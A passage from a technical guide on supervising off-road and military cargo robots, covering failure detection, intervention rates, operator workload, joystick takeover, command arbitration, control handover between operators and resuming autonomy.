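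After the trip, the operator can mark a newly found ditch on the map or move a waypoint that caused trouble, so that the next operator doesn't run into the same problem. Engineers also learn from the logs. Rana and colleagues replay each recorded drive with the software's predicted path drawn over the real one to see whether a bad model of the vehicle's motion caused the problem.

### Failures that the vehicle can report

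The autonomy software can report a failure only if its programmers included a test for it. The easiest test is whether the planner has found a path.

Tall grass often fails that test, because a planner that relies on shape alone treats it as a wall. The operator's screen shows a block of high-cost cells across the track, and the planned line disappears. The vehicle then stops and reports that it has no path, even though the video shows only grass.

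*PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Warthog, a large wheeled UGV, on a 1,277-metre route. With a planner that judged terrain only by its shape, the robot drove itself for 12.3% of the grassy stretch. Over the whole route it needed 11 interventions, 8 of them for ground it could have crossed.

Their remedy keeps that planner but adds a second opinion when it finds no path. The system sends laser images of the blocked patch to GPT-5, a model that can interpret pictures, which scores the expected power use, vibration and wheel slip from 0 to 1. It combines the scores as

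difficulty = 0.37 × power + 0.34 × vibration + 0.29 × slip

The weights reflect how closely each score had matched measurements from real drives. If the planner still finds no path with the revised costs, the system requests human help. With this addition, the Warthog crossed all the grass by itself and needed 3 interventions on the route, at a closed gate, a fallen branch and a dummy representing a person. Stopping was right in all three cases. However, the route took 65 minutes instead of 45.

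A narrow gap can make the vehicle oscillate. If the cargo vehicle has only 20 centimetres to spare on each side, small changes in the map can make the left side look blocked one moment and the right side the next. The planned path flips from side to side on the screen while the vehicle twitches or shuffles back and forth. With Nav2's example settings, the software reports a failure if the robot has not moved 0.5 metres within 10 seconds; Nature Robots' example uses 0.2 metres over the same time. Both checks detect a vehicle twitching on the spot but miss one that keeps rolling 0.6 metres forward and 0.6 metres back, so the operator has to notice that movement.

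A stale map is easy to detect when something new blocks the way, because the vehicle halts on a track that the map shows as clear. When Viswanath and colleagues' robot met an unmapped heap of sand, the local planner stopped it, the software added the heap to the global map, and the robot found another way to its goal without human help. A stale map is more dangerous when something has disappeared, such as a culvert that has washed away, because the map still shows the route as passable and the onboard sensors have to detect the drop in time.

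### Failures that a person has to notice

Ditches are hard for sensors to detect because they don't rise above the ground. If a scanner is 1.5 metres above the ground and 10 metres from a one-metre-wide ditch, a beam that just clears the near edge hits the far wall only 15 centimetres down, and everything below that is hidden. The operator may see a thin strip of missing data on the map, with the planned route crossing it, and perhaps a dark band in the video. Viswanath and colleagues found that quarries, which onboard sensors also struggle to detect, showed up clearly in aerial laser scans. They judged it too dangerous to run the local planner alone near quarry edges. *Learning Orientation Field for OSM-Guided Autonomous Navigation* (2025) lists vehicles stuck in roadside ditches among the failures of robots following routes from a public map.

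Position drift is even harder to spot on a map, because the software draws the vehicle at its calculated position. An error of 1% of the distance travelled adds up to 6 metres by the end of the cargo route. The icon may be on the line while the video shows the vehicle in the field beside the track. Rana and colleagues check for drift by plotting the estimated path and the satellite position on the same satellite image. If the enemy is jamming satellite signals, the operator needs landmarks. An operator who expects a barn on the left at 300 metres can tell something is wrong if it doesn't appear.

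Software can also misjudge an obstacle that its sensors detect. In Triest and colleagues' trials, one version planned a path straight through a set of traffic cones, which were absent from its training data. A partial remedy is to plan for the worse possibilities instead of the average. If a patch of ground has an 80% chance of carrying a penalty of 1 and a 20% chance of carrying a penalty of 10, the average penalty is 2.8, but the average of the worst fifth is 10. When the planner gave more weight to these bad outcomes, it steered the vehicle around the cones.

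The same kind of estimate can trigger a call for help. In *AnyTraverse* (2025), the software calls an operator when its confidence in the ground ahead is low or the scene is unfamiliar. Most calls came early in each new environment and then levelled off. This catches many problems that an operator would otherwise have to notice, but not those where the software makes a mistake with high confidence.

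Some faults that look like bad driving are caused by hardware. Rana and colleagues' truck failed to navigate properly on hot days because its processor had slowed down to avoid overheating. On one outing, heat also shut down the onboard router and cut the communication link. The team built monitoring that detects corrupted or slow sensor data, so the system can report faults of this kind if someone has thought to test for them.

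### How far off-road vehicles drove in 2025 and 2026

Researchers often measure off-road autonomy by the distance a vehicle drives per human intervention. The table below lists the Warthog's speeds in Jiao and colleagues' trials as averages over the whole route, including stops.

| Vehicle and software | Speed | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Warthog, shape only (Jiao and colleagues) | 0.5 m/s | 69 m |
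| Warthog, shape plus GPT-5 (Jiao and colleagues) | 0.3 m/s | 413 m |
| Warthog, local planner only (Viswanath and colleagues) | up to 2 m/s | 135 m |
| Warthog, global and local planners (Viswanath and colleagues) | up to 2 m/s | 876 m |
| Full-size all-terrain vehicle, four methods (Triest and colleagues) | 4.3–5.2 m/s | 350–1,400 m |

With one intervention every 876 metres, the cargo vehicle would need help about twice in every three trips. With one every 413 metres, it would need help about three times in every two trips, and at 0.3 m/s each trip would take over half an hour instead of five minutes.

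These figures are rough because they rest on few interventions. The 876 metres comes from two interventions in 1.75 kilometres, which is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from about 240 metres to 7 kilometres. Viswanath and colleagues' robot needed eight interventions in about 5.8 kilometres over all seven routes, or one every 730 metres. Triest and colleagues' range comes from a 1.4-kilometre course in snow, where the four methods each needed one to four interventions.

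Definitions of an intervention differ too. Triest and colleagues' safety operator could step in only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle had stopped making progress. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) also counts an intervention when the robot commits to a route it could leave only by doubling back. The same drive could therefore produce different scores, so the table is a poor guide to which system is best.

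Some vehicles went much faster. Rana and colleagues' truck, weighing 11 to 13 kilograms, drove itself over rough ground at 6 to 10 m/s. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes soldiers sending self-driving vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise in November 2025. It reports that RACER vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention, but gives no distances. The nearly 20-kilometre Ukrainian run, on a route scanned beforehand, was far longer than any of the research trials. The trials suggest that, without such a detailed scan, a careful operator should expect to step in roughly every few hundred metres to a kilometre.

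### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), offer a way to calculate how much attention autonomy frees. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before it can be left alone again. The number of vehicles one person can handle, called fan-out, is

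fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If the cargo vehicle can drive for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1, or five vehicles. During the 60 seconds, the operator can give 15 seconds to each of four other vehicles before returning to the first. With only one vehicle, the five-minute trip takes about one minute of attention, which leaves the operator about four minutes to watch for drones.

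Five is an upper limit because it assumes that the vehicles never need attention at the same time and that the operator never rests. If each of the five needs attention for a random 20% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time, and all but one of those will have to wait. If the operator also needs 10 seconds after each switch to work out where the vehicle is, the interaction time rises to 25 seconds and the fan-out falls to 3.4, which means the operator can handle at most three vehicles.

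Demand on operators is also uneven. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), walking robots covered more than 80% of their distance autonomously, but the safety operator intervened often and briefly in some parts of the missions and hardly at all in others. An average neglect time would overstate the operator's spare capacity in the difficult parts. Vehicles can also fail together. Five cargo vehicles on the same muddy track may all stop at the same flooded dip, and jamming could affect every position estimate at once. A commander who plans for average demand will have too few operators when this happens.

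Neglect time can be as long as the time between interventions only if the vehicle reliably detects its own failures and stops safely. At 2 m/s, a vehicle covers 876 metres in just over seven minutes. If that were the neglect time and each intervention took a minute, the formula would give a fan-out of about eight. But the safety operators in such trials were there to step in before a crash, and a vehicle ignored for seven minutes might crash before its operator returned to it.

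### Why watching is hard

Until vehicles can do that, someone has to watch, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a clock-like hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A moving video is more interesting than a clock hand, but the problem gets worse as autonomy improves. If the cargo vehicle needed help only once in 100 trips, its operator would watch for more than eight hours between interventions.

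Good performance also encourages over-trust. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. People caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, than when it kept changing. An operator who has watched 50 smooth trips may similarly stop checking the planned line. Baker and colleagues mention two other risks of the supervisor's role, low trust and boredom. A nervous operator who keeps stopping the vehicle for harmless bushes loses much of the benefit of autonomy.

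Even an operator who notices a problem may not understand it quickly, because someone who has not been making the decisions has a weaker grasp of the situation. Psychologists call this being out of the loop. Endsley and Kiris studied it with a simulated car-navigation task in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). When the automated adviser failed, people who had relied on it fully took longer to make decisions than those who had been working without it.

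If the cargo vehicle's operator takes 5 seconds instead of 1 to recognise a problem and press stop, the stopping distance at 2 m/s grows from 3.6 to 11.6 metres, which is too far to avoid a ditch that becomes visible only 5 metres ahead. The operator can still catch failures that develop more slowly, such as drift towards a field or a route that leads to the wrong bridge. Asking the operator to approve every 50-metre leg would help keep them involved, but it would interrupt them every 25 seconds and take up much of the attention that autonomous driving had freed.

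## How an operator takes control with the joystick

A takeover transfers control of a vehicle from its autonomous software to the operator. Suppose the operator sees on the screen that the cargo vehicle's planned route crosses a ditch the software has not detected. To take over, the operator must do something that the vehicle is programmed to treat as a takeover command. A program on the vehicle, called the arbiter, must then send the joystick's commands to the motors instead of the autonomous software's.

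### Four triggers

The simplest way for an operator to take control is with a mode switch, which is what ArduPilot, a free autopilot for drones, boats and rovers, uses. ArduPilot's *Auto Mode* advises operators who notice odd behaviour during a mission to flip the radio transmitter's mode switch to Manual or Hold. For a three-position switch, ArduPilot's *Rover Control Modes* recommends using one position for Hold, another for Manual, and the third for Steering or Auto. If Hold is in the middle, the vehicle would stop as the switch passes through Hold on the way from Auto to Manual.

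The switch stays where the operator puts it, which leaves both hands free for driving. However, an operator in a hurry can choose the wrong position, and whoever set up the transmitter may have assigned an unsuitable mode to a position. *Drive Modes (Differential Rover)*, from the manual for PX4, another free autopilot, lists the modes that work on a rover and warns that selecting any other will stop the vehicle or may cause undefined behaviour.

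Moving the stick can also trigger the takeover. This is fast, because the operator has to move the stick anyway, but the software needs a rule to tell a deliberate push from an accidental knock. PX4's *Mission Mode* describes an older rule based on how far the stick moves. PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* describes a newer one, introduced in version 1.18, based on how fast it moves. By default, pushing the stick halfway in about half a second gives control to the pilot. Holding the stick still does not trigger a takeover, however far it is from the centre.

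The newer rule prevents a stick that rests off-centre from triggering a takeover by itself, but a gentle push may not trigger one either. An operator who takes 2 seconds to ease the stick halfway moves it at a quarter of the required speed, so the autopilot continues its mission. PX4 offers stick takeover only on multicopters and on vertical take-off aircraft while they hover. The operator of a PX4 rover has to change the rover's mode instead, which an experienced drone pilot could easily forget.

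The dead-man switch, which the operator has to hold while driving, can also start the takeover. On a research robot described in STRANDS's *Scitos cmd vel mux*, the joystick gets priority as soon as the operator presses the switch. Knocking the stick without pressing the switch does nothing. Pressing the switch with the stick centred usually commands a speed of zero, so the most likely accident is an unwanted stop, which is harmless on most of the cargo route but not on a railway crossing.

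A dead-man switch depends on the operator's grip. A thumb gets tired on a long detour, and a startled person may let go or squeeze harder. Some industrial robots have a three-position switch that stops the machine in either case.

In ArduPilot's rover software, an engineer can also wire a switch to the autopilot so that the motor runs in Auto mode only while someone holds the switch, according to the *Complete Parameter List* for version 4.2.1. This suits a test in which someone walks beside the vehicle, but it doesn't let that person steer.

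With a software request, the operator control unit sends the vehicle a request for control, and the vehicle replies. The operator might have to open a menu, select the vehicle and press "take control". An operator is unlikely to do all that by accident, but it is slow, and the vehicle may reject the request or the radio may lose a message. Requests are most useful when several people could control the same vehicle.

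The times below are rough estimates for a trained operator who has already decided to act. They exclude the radio delay.

| Trigger | Time needed | Risk of accidental takeover | Risk of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode switch | 0.3 s with a finger on it, otherwise about 1 s | Low to moderate: a hand or sleeve catches it | Moderate: the operator picks the wrong position |
| Stick movement | 0.1–0.5 s | High: someone knocks the stick | Moderate: the push is too small or too slow |
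| Dead-man switch | 0.2–0.3 s | Moderate, but usually only stops the vehicle | Moderate: the operator forgets to hold it or loses grip |
| Software request | 1–2 s | Very low | Highest: a refusal or a lost message |

A dead-man switch is probably the best choice for the cargo vehicle. It lets the operator take control nearly as fast as a joystick without one, and pressing the switch by accident is less dangerous than steering by accident.

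### How the arbiter chooses

Many ROS robots use a free program called twist_mux as their arbiter. Its developers still maintain it. Version 4.5.0, which ROS dates to February 2026, added warnings about priority settings.

Each source of driving commands, such as the joystick or the navigation software, has a priority from 0 to 255 and a timeout. Whenever a command arrives, twist_mux in effect does the following:

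1. It records when the command arrived.
2. It rules out every source whose latest command is older than that source's timeout.
3. It rules out every source whose priority is lower than that of an active lock.
4. It selects the highest-priority source that remains.
5. If the new command came from that source, it sends the command on unchanged. Otherwise it discards it.

A lock is a separate on/off signal that blocks low-priority sources. For example, a pause button can activate a lock with the same priority as the joystick. This blocks navigation but leaves the joystick working.

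A typical configuration gives navigation a priority of 10 and the joystick a priority of 100, both with a timeout of 0.5 seconds. Suppose the cargo vehicle's navigation software is sending a 2 m/s command every 0.05 seconds. The operator then holds the dead-man switch and pushes the stick far enough to command 1 m/s.

| Time | New command | Live sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | Navigation: 2 m/s | Navigation | Motors receive 2 m/s |
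| 0.05 s | Navigation: 2 m/s | Navigation | Motors receive 2 m/s |
| 0.07 s | Joystick: 1 m/s | Navigation, joystick | Motors receive 1 m/s |
| 0.10 s | Navigation: 2 m/s | Navigation, joystick | Arbiter discards it |
| 0.12 s | Joystick: 1 m/s | Navigation, joystick | Motors receive 1 m/s |

The operator takes control when the first joystick command reaches the vehicle. The arbiter then stops passing on the navigation software's commands, so the takeover needs no confirmation from that software and works even if the software is malfunctioning.

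This arrangement relies on the joystick sending no driving commands when nobody is using it. ROS's *joy* program keeps repeating the last stick reading, so if each reading became a driving command, the joystick would always be treated as in use, and its constant zero-speed commands would block navigation commands from reaching the motors. Requiring the operator to hold a dead-man switch while driving with the joystick prevents this.

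The timeout determines how many joystick commands in a row can be lost before the takeover ends. At 20 commands a second, a 0.5-second timeout tolerates nine missing commands, while the 0.2 seconds used in the example settings for ROS's *twist mux controller*, a newer version of the arbiter, tolerates three. After a longer gap, navigation would regain control of the motors while the operator was still holding the stick.

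PAL Robotics' *joystick_relay* describes a companion program that can switch the joystick's priority on and off. If the operator turns on a lock with a priority of 100, navigation stays blocked even when the joystick stops sending commands. The vehicle will then halt if its motor controller is set to stop it when commands cease.

The arbiter can control only the commands that pass through it. If an engineer's test program sends commands straight to the motors, the joystick's priority has no effect on them. ROS's example therefore includes an input for commands of unknown origin, with a priority of 1, and the STRANDS robot has a similar lowest-priority input for programs written without the arbiter in mind.

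The arbiter also ranks commands by source and does not evaluate the commands themselves. If the operator's video froze two seconds ago, the joystick still overrides navigation, even though the vehicle's sensors may provide much better information about hazards such as a ditch.

### When moving the stick does not take over

Moving the steering stick does not take an ArduPilot rover out of Auto mode. If the operator has turned on the stick mixing setting, the autopilot adds the operator's steering to its own. Otherwise, the operator has to change mode before the stick can steer.

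Stick mixing is a form of shared control in which the operator's stick input is combined with the autopilot's steering. If the operator pushes the stick right to avoid a ditch, the autopilot steers left to bring the vehicle back to its planned line, so the operator has to push harder. When the operator centres the stick, the vehicle heads for the line again. Stick mixing is therefore convenient for dodging a puddle but poorly suited to correcting a bad route, because the autopilot keeps steering back towards that route.

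During a mission, raising the throttle stick from 75% to 100% increases the rover's speed linearly from its set speed to its maximum. If the cargo vehicle had a set speed of 2 m/s and a maximum of 5 m/s, pushing the stick to 87.5% would raise its speed to 3.5 m/s. An operator who pushed the stick forward expecting to take control would instead make the vehicle go faster while it continued its mission.

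In PX4's Offboard mode, an external computer drives the vehicle. The operator's manual controls can then only change the mode, according to *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*. An operator who moves the stick without first switching modes may conclude that the radio has failed.

The operator control unit should always show whether the stick is in use. The *UGV Control Interoperability Profile (IOP), Version 0* (2011), from the US Army's project office for robotic systems (RS JPO), recommends an indicator that stays visible on every screen while the hand controller is disengaged. It classes disengagement as a warning, the most serious of its three alert levels, so a tone also sounds.

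### What happens to the goal

When an operator takes over with the joystick, the vehicle may still have a destination in memory. While the operator drives around a fallen tree, for example, the software can keep that goal active in the background, pause it, or cancel it.

If twist_mux alone handles the takeover, the navigation goal stays active. The navigation software keeps planning and sending commands, which twist_mux discards while the operator is driving. This makes a short detour easy, because the planner already has a fresh route when the operator finishes. However, the software receives no information about why the operator intervened. If the operator took over because the next waypoint was on the wrong side of a ditch, the vehicle will head for that waypoint again as soon as the software regains control of the motors.

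When the operator leaves Auto mode, ArduPilot pauses the mission and stores the command it was carrying out. It continues from that command when the operator selects Auto again, unless the operator has changed a setting to make it start from the beginning. Disarming the vehicle or rebooting the autopilot also resets the mission to its first command. If the cargo vehicle's operator rebooted the autopilot at 400 metres, the vehicle might turn around and head for the first waypoint.

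*UGV-CBRN* (Schwaiger, Muster and colleagues, 2024) describes a tracked robot that cancels its goal. The researchers built it for the Austrian Armed Forces to respond to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear disasters. It explores and maps a site by itself while recording radiation. Its operator monitors it from a distance and uses a gamepad and live video to help with riskier tasks, such as taking samples and closing valves.

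The robot has two arbiters. The first chooses between the speed commands of the operator and those of the navigation software, and the operator always wins. The second chooses the goal from four sources, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. A return routine, which sends the robot back to its starting point, for example when it loses its connection.
2. A program that clears the planned path if the operator starts driving.
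3. A goal that the operator has set on the map.
4. A goal from the exploration software.

Suppose the robot is heading down a corridor towards an unmapped room, and the operator sees a loose cable on the floor and pushes the gamepad's stick. The first arbiter immediately passes the gamepad's speed commands to the motors. The second gives priority to the program that clears the planned path, and the robot discards its goal. When the operator stops driving, the first arbiter waits 5 seconds before it accepts navigation commands again. Schwaiger and colleagues added this wait to keep the robot from switching back and forth between the two sources. After the wait, exploration can supply a new goal.

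Cancelling the goal prevents the robot from suddenly setting off for a place the operator has just decided to avoid. Losing the goal matters little here because the exploration software can generate another. On the cargo run, though, the operator would have to re-enter, or at least reload, the remaining waypoints after every small detour.

The return routine ranks above goals set on the map, so clicking on a new destination while the robot is returning would apparently not change where it goes. The operator could still drive the robot with the gamepad, because the operator always has priority in the first arbiter. The interface should make this difference between the map and the gamepad clear.

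Schwaiger and colleagues tested the robot in 2023 at a decommissioned Austrian nuclear power plant and at a disaster-training site. They describe the maps it made and its attempts to take samples and close valves, but report no measurements of the takeovers. The design has worked in the field, but the trials don't show that cancelling a goal is safer than pausing it. For a delivery route, pausing seems better, provided the vehicle waits for the operator to confirm the next waypoint before moving.

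### Switching without a jump in speed

When the arbiter switches sources, the commanded speed can jump. If the autonomy is driving at 2 m/s and the operator takes over with the stick centred, the command drops to zero. If the stick is fully forward and its maximum is 5 m/s, the command rises to 5 m/s. In response, a loaded vehicle can brake or accelerate hard enough to shift its cargo.

The simplest remedy is to limit acceleration after the arbiter, so the limit applies to every source. With a limit of 1 m/s², the cargo vehicle takes 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s. At 2 m/s², it takes 1 second and 1 metre. A sensible designer would set a low limit for speeding up and a higher one for braking, because stopping too slowly can put the vehicle in the ditch, which is worse than the nuisance of a slow start.

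Another method blends the two commands:

speed command = (1 − k) × autonomy's speed + k × joystick's speed

Here k rises from 0 to 1 during the takeover. If the autonomy commands 2 m/s and the joystick commands 1 m/s, the blended command is 1.5 m/s when k is 0.5. The change is smooth, but the autonomy keeps some influence until the blend ends. If the operator took over because the autonomy was steering towards a ditch, even half a second of that influence is unwelcome. Limiting acceleration avoids this drawback.

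When an operator changes mode, the new mode can also start from the vehicle's current motion. PX4's *Auto Modes* describes a rover mode called Guided Course, which holds a fixed direction and speed. If the rover is moving forwards at more than 0.5 m/s when the operator selects the mode, it keeps its current course and speed. If it is stationary or reversing, it stops and waits for a speed command.

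A joystick could work in the same way. The cargo vehicle would continue at 2 m/s after the takeover, and the operator would push the stick forward to speed up or pull it back to slow down. However, centring the stick would no longer stop the vehicle. In the manual mode described in PX4's *Flight Modes (Rover)*, centring the sticks stops the motors, so the operator can stop them by letting go of a spring-loaded stick. That protection matters more than a smooth takeover, especially if the operator may be startled or distracted.

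Steering can jump as well. If the operator takes over halfway through a left turn around the tree, with the stick pushed forward but not sideways, the vehicle straightens out. With a reaction time of 1 second and a delay of 0.3 seconds, it travels 2.6 metres at 2 m/s before the operator's correction takes effect. That may be far enough to hit the tree. Acceleration limits make the change less abrupt but don't restore the turn. Unless there is a good reason to keep moving, the operator should let the vehicle stop before steering.

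### Taking over from another operator

A driver near the track, a medic with a tablet and a commander at headquarters could all have operator control units that can control the same cargo vehicle. If each unit sent commands whenever somebody touched it, the vehicle might follow one person's speed command and then another's steering command.

JAUS, a set of standard messages for unmanned vehicles published by the engineering body SAE International, includes a service called Access Control. According to OpenJAUS, which publishes a reference to the standard, this service gives one controller exclusive control until that controller releases it, times out, or gives way to a controller with more authority. Every controller has a numerical authority code. The vehicle has a default code, which is the minimum needed to gain control, and a current code, which it sets to match the code of the controller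 in charge.

A controller starts by sending a message described in OpenJAUS's *Message RequestControl* (2019), which contains its authority code. The state table in OpenJAUS's *AccessControl* gives the vehicle's possible responses:

| Situation | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|
| Nobody has control, and the requester's code is at least the default | Confirms control and starts a timer |
| Nobody has control, and the requester's code is below the default | Replies that the authority is insufficient |
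| Someone else has control with an equal or higher code | Replies that the authority is insufficient |
| Someone else has control with a lower code | Confirms control for the requester and notifies the previous controller |
| The current controller releases control | Confirms the release and returns to its default code |

Suppose the cargo vehicle's default code is 50, the driver and the medic each have a code of 100, and the commander has 150. The driver requests control and gets it. The medic then requests control, but the vehicle refuses because the medic's code only equals the driver's. When the commander requests control, the vehicle accepts, sends the driver a Reject Control message, and ignores the driver's joystick from then on.

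The message names are confusing. When a vehicle refuses a request for control, it replies with a Confirm Control message whose response code indicates insufficient authority. A Reject Control message usually means that the recipient no longer has control, but according to OpenJAUS's *Message RejectControl* (2019), it can also mean that the vehicle could not process a request to release control. An operator control unit should translate these messages into plain words, because a driver who sees only "reject" may not realise that the joystick has stopped working.

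An operator can take control from someone with a lower code without their consent, which the standard calls pre-emption. This is useful if the driver is injured or has lost contact, but dangerous if the driver is steering around a tree. The commander may also have an older picture and not know why the vehicle is turning. A voice call before the request is a simple precaution, and the commander's unit could require a moving vehicle to be stopped before requesting control.

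When the commander releases control, the vehicle goes back to having no controller, and the driver has to send a new request to regain control. If the commander and driver each assume that the other is in charge, the vehicle remains without a controller.

A vehicle can use both JAUS authority codes and twist_mux priorities. The authority code determines whose operator control unit can command the vehicle, and the twist_mux priorities then determine whether that person's joystick commands override those from the navigation software. ArduPilot has a simpler safeguard against stray commands. An operator can set the vehicle to accept messages only from the expected ground station, which keeps the medic's tablet from interfering but provides no way to negotiate a handover.

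### What the Army recommended in 2011

The RS JPO profile gives guidelines for building operator control units that use JAUS-based messages to work with different Army vehicles. Because operators may compete for the same vehicle or share it, the profile calls for a priority scheme that gives access to a single user. An operator can ask to control the vehicle's movement, control its payload, or monitor it, which is the default. One soldier could drive the cargo vehicle while another controlled its camera, and each could see on the screen who had which role.

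The profile also recommends putting the emergency stop on a physical switch under a protective cover, which makes an accidental stop less likely. It recommends putting the controls for requesting a role, starting joystick driving and pausing the autonomy on the first level of the software, where the operator can reach them with one or two presses.

An operator who was only monitoring the vehicle might therefore need up to four presses before the joystick worked, two to request control of movement and two to start joystick driving. At half a second each, four presses take 2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 5 m/s covers 10 metres. An operator who already had control of movement would need only one or two presses. Giving the supervising operator control of movement before the trip starts is an easy way to save time.

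The profile was a first version and left much to later versions, including more detailed standards for selecting modes and controlling movement. It is better evidence of how the Army approached the problem in 2011 than of what the Army requires now.

### Pausing, stopping and taking over

The profile has separate commands for pausing the autonomy, stopping the vehicle, sending an emergency stop and driving by joystick. The first three leave the vehicle in different states, though they may look alike on the screen because each brings it to rest.

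| Action | What the vehicle does | What happens to the goal | How it moves again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops following its plan | The software keeps it | The operator sends a resume command |
| Ordinary stop | Brakes under normal control | Depends on the software | The operator or the autonomy sends a new driving command |
| Emergency stop | Halts and refuses all driving commands | Depends on the software | Someone deliberately resets it |
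| Takeover | Follows the joystick | The software keeps, pauses or cancels it | It can keep moving throughout |

A pause suits a temporary problem, such as a soldier crossing the track, because the vehicle can then continue its trip without replanning. It works only if the autonomy software responds correctly to the command. If the operator suspects that this software has gone wrong, an ordinary stop that the arbiter ranks above navigation is safer, and an emergency stop that bypasses the driving software is safer still.

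An ordinary stop may not keep the vehicle stopped. For example, a stop button might send a speed of zero through twist_mux with a high priority, but only while the operator holds it. When the operator lets go, the stop command times out, and any navigation commands still arriving will move the vehicle again. To keep the vehicle stationary, the button should also pause the autonomy or activate a lock.

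An emergency stop avoids this, but the operator must then reset the stop before driving the vehicle again, for example off a railway crossing. Lifting the protective cover also takes time, and if it adds half a second, a vehicle at 2 m/s travels another metre. It makes sense to put an uncovered button for an ordinary stop next to the joystick and keep the emergency stop for cases in which ordinary control has failed or can't be trusted.

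The operator can best handle the fallen tree by pausing the vehicle, looking around with the camera, and taking over the driving once they understand the situation.

### How long a takeover takes

The stopping distances for manual driving were calculated for an operator who reacts within 1 second. A supervisor who is out of the loop needs longer. The allowance of 3 extra seconds to notice the problem and get oriented is an assumption, and the actual delay will vary with the operator, the display and the hazard.

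The table below adds those 3 seconds to the earlier calculation, with a braking rate of 2 m/s².

| Stage | Time | Distance at 2 m/s | Distance at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem and get oriented | 3 s | 6.0 m | 15.0 m |
| React and operate the control | 1 s | 2.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Picture and command delay | 0.3 s | 0.6 m | 1.5 m |
| Brake to a halt | 1 s at 2 m/s, 2.5 s at 5 m/s | 1.0 m | 6.25 m |
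| Total | 5.3 s at 2 m/s, 6.8 s at 5 m/s | 9.6 m | 27.75 m |

If the operator takes 3 seconds to notice the problem and get oriented, a vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels another 15 metres, which increases its stopping distance from 12.75 to 27.75 metres. A 6-second delay would increase it to almost 43 metres.

The choice of trigger matters much less, unless the trigger is very slow. A dead-man switch that takes 0.3 seconds fits easily into the 1 second allowed for reacting. A software request that takes 2 seconds, followed by a wait of up to 0.3 seconds for the vehicle's confirmation, could lengthen the reaction stage by as much as 1.3 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels 6.5 metres.

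An operator who steers away instead of stopping still needs the first 3 seconds to work out which way is clear. Steering may even take longer than stopping, because the operator has to understand the scene fairly well to steer but can press stop without understanding much of it. This is another reason to stop first if the place is safe enough.

If a person is the only protection against a ditch that can't be recognised until it is 5 metres ahead, the extra 3 seconds cut the safe speed from about 2.6 m/s to about 1.1 m/s, a slow walk. At that speed, the 600-metre cargo run would take more than nine minutes instead of five.

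## How control returns to the autonomy, and what happens when the link fails

Release is harder to define than takeover. An operator who grabs the joystick almost certainly wants to drive, but a centred stick might mean that the operator wants the vehicle to stop, wants the autonomy to carry on, or has dropped the controller. Misinterpreting the release can set a parked vehicle moving.

### Zero speed and silence

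A centred joystick sends zero-speed commands while the operator holds the dead-man switch, and no commands once the operator releases it.

When the operator releases the enable button, the program in ROS's *teleop_twist_joy.cpp* sends a single zero-speed command to stop the robot, then sends nothing more. A similar program began sending this stop command only in August 2020, according to ROS's *Changelog for package joystick_interrupt*.

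Without that last command, the vehicle would keep following the previous one until a timeout expired. By default, ROS's wheel controller treats a command as stale after 0.5 seconds and then stops the vehicle. At 2 m/s, the cargo vehicle covers 1 metre before it starts to brake, and another metre while braking at 2 m/s². The radio can easily lose a single message, so the designer still has to allow for the metre travelled before braking. A timeout of 0.2 seconds would cut that distance to 0.4 metres, but the vehicle would then brake at every brief fade in the signal. If the wheel controller has no timeout, the vehicle keeps following the last command it received indefinitely.

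### Automatic and explicit release

With automatic release, control returns to the autonomy once the joystick has sent no commands for a set time. The arbiter twist_mux works this way if the navigation software still has an active goal. Suppose the operator parks the cargo vehicle so that a soldier can unload it, then lets go of the dead-man switch. The joystick's last zero-speed command expires half a second later. The arbiter then passes on the next navigation command, for 2 m/s, and the vehicle drives off while the soldier is reaching into the cargo bay.

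A longer wait doesn't solve the problem, because even in the 5 seconds that Schwaiger and colleagues use, someone can walk up to a vehicle that looks parked.

Sabanto's *Auto Resume* describes a driverless tractor that uses a timer in the opposite way. The tractor pauses when it loses its cellular connection or precise satellite positioning, or when its steering malfunctions. If the system resolves the fault within 15 seconds, the tractor restarts by itself. Otherwise it stays stopped and the system notifies the operator. Sabanto advises people to wait 15 to 30 seconds before approaching a paused tractor. That is workable in an empty field, but a soldier under fire will not wait that long to approach a supply vehicle.

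With explicit release, the vehicle stays where it is until the operator presses a button or changes mode. An operator may forget to do this and leave the vehicle standing in the open, but an on-screen reminder can prevent most of these cases. The cargo vehicle should stop and stay stopped when the operator lets go, and only a deliberate press should restart the autonomy, because a late delivery is usually less harmful than an unexpected start.

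Even when an operator deliberately returns control to the autonomy, the vehicle can move faster than expected. On an ArduPilot rover, the throttle stick still affects speed in Auto, so an operator who has been driving manually with the stick fully forward and selects Auto without moving it back would send the vehicle off at its maximum speed.

### Where the vehicle rejoins its route

After a detour, the autonomy also needs a point to head for. The Army's 2011 profile for operator control units lists three options for resuming: the next waypoint in the plan, a waypoint the operator selects, or the closest waypoint. The profile does not define these options further, and they can lead to very different paths.

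Suppose a ditch crosses the cargo route at 415 metres and ends 8 metres north of the track. The software has not detected it. The operator takes over at 403 metres (T), drives around its northern end, and stops at P, 420 metres along the route and 6 metres north of it. The sketch is not to scale.

```
            . . . . .
          .     #     P
         .      #
A-------T-------#---------------B-----------------------C
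400 m           #             450 m                   500 m
                #
```

| Resume option | Path from P | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Next waypoint (B) | 31 m forward | Avoids the ditch |
| Operator selects C | 80 m forward, passing about 4 m north of B | Avoids the ditch but skips a waypoint |
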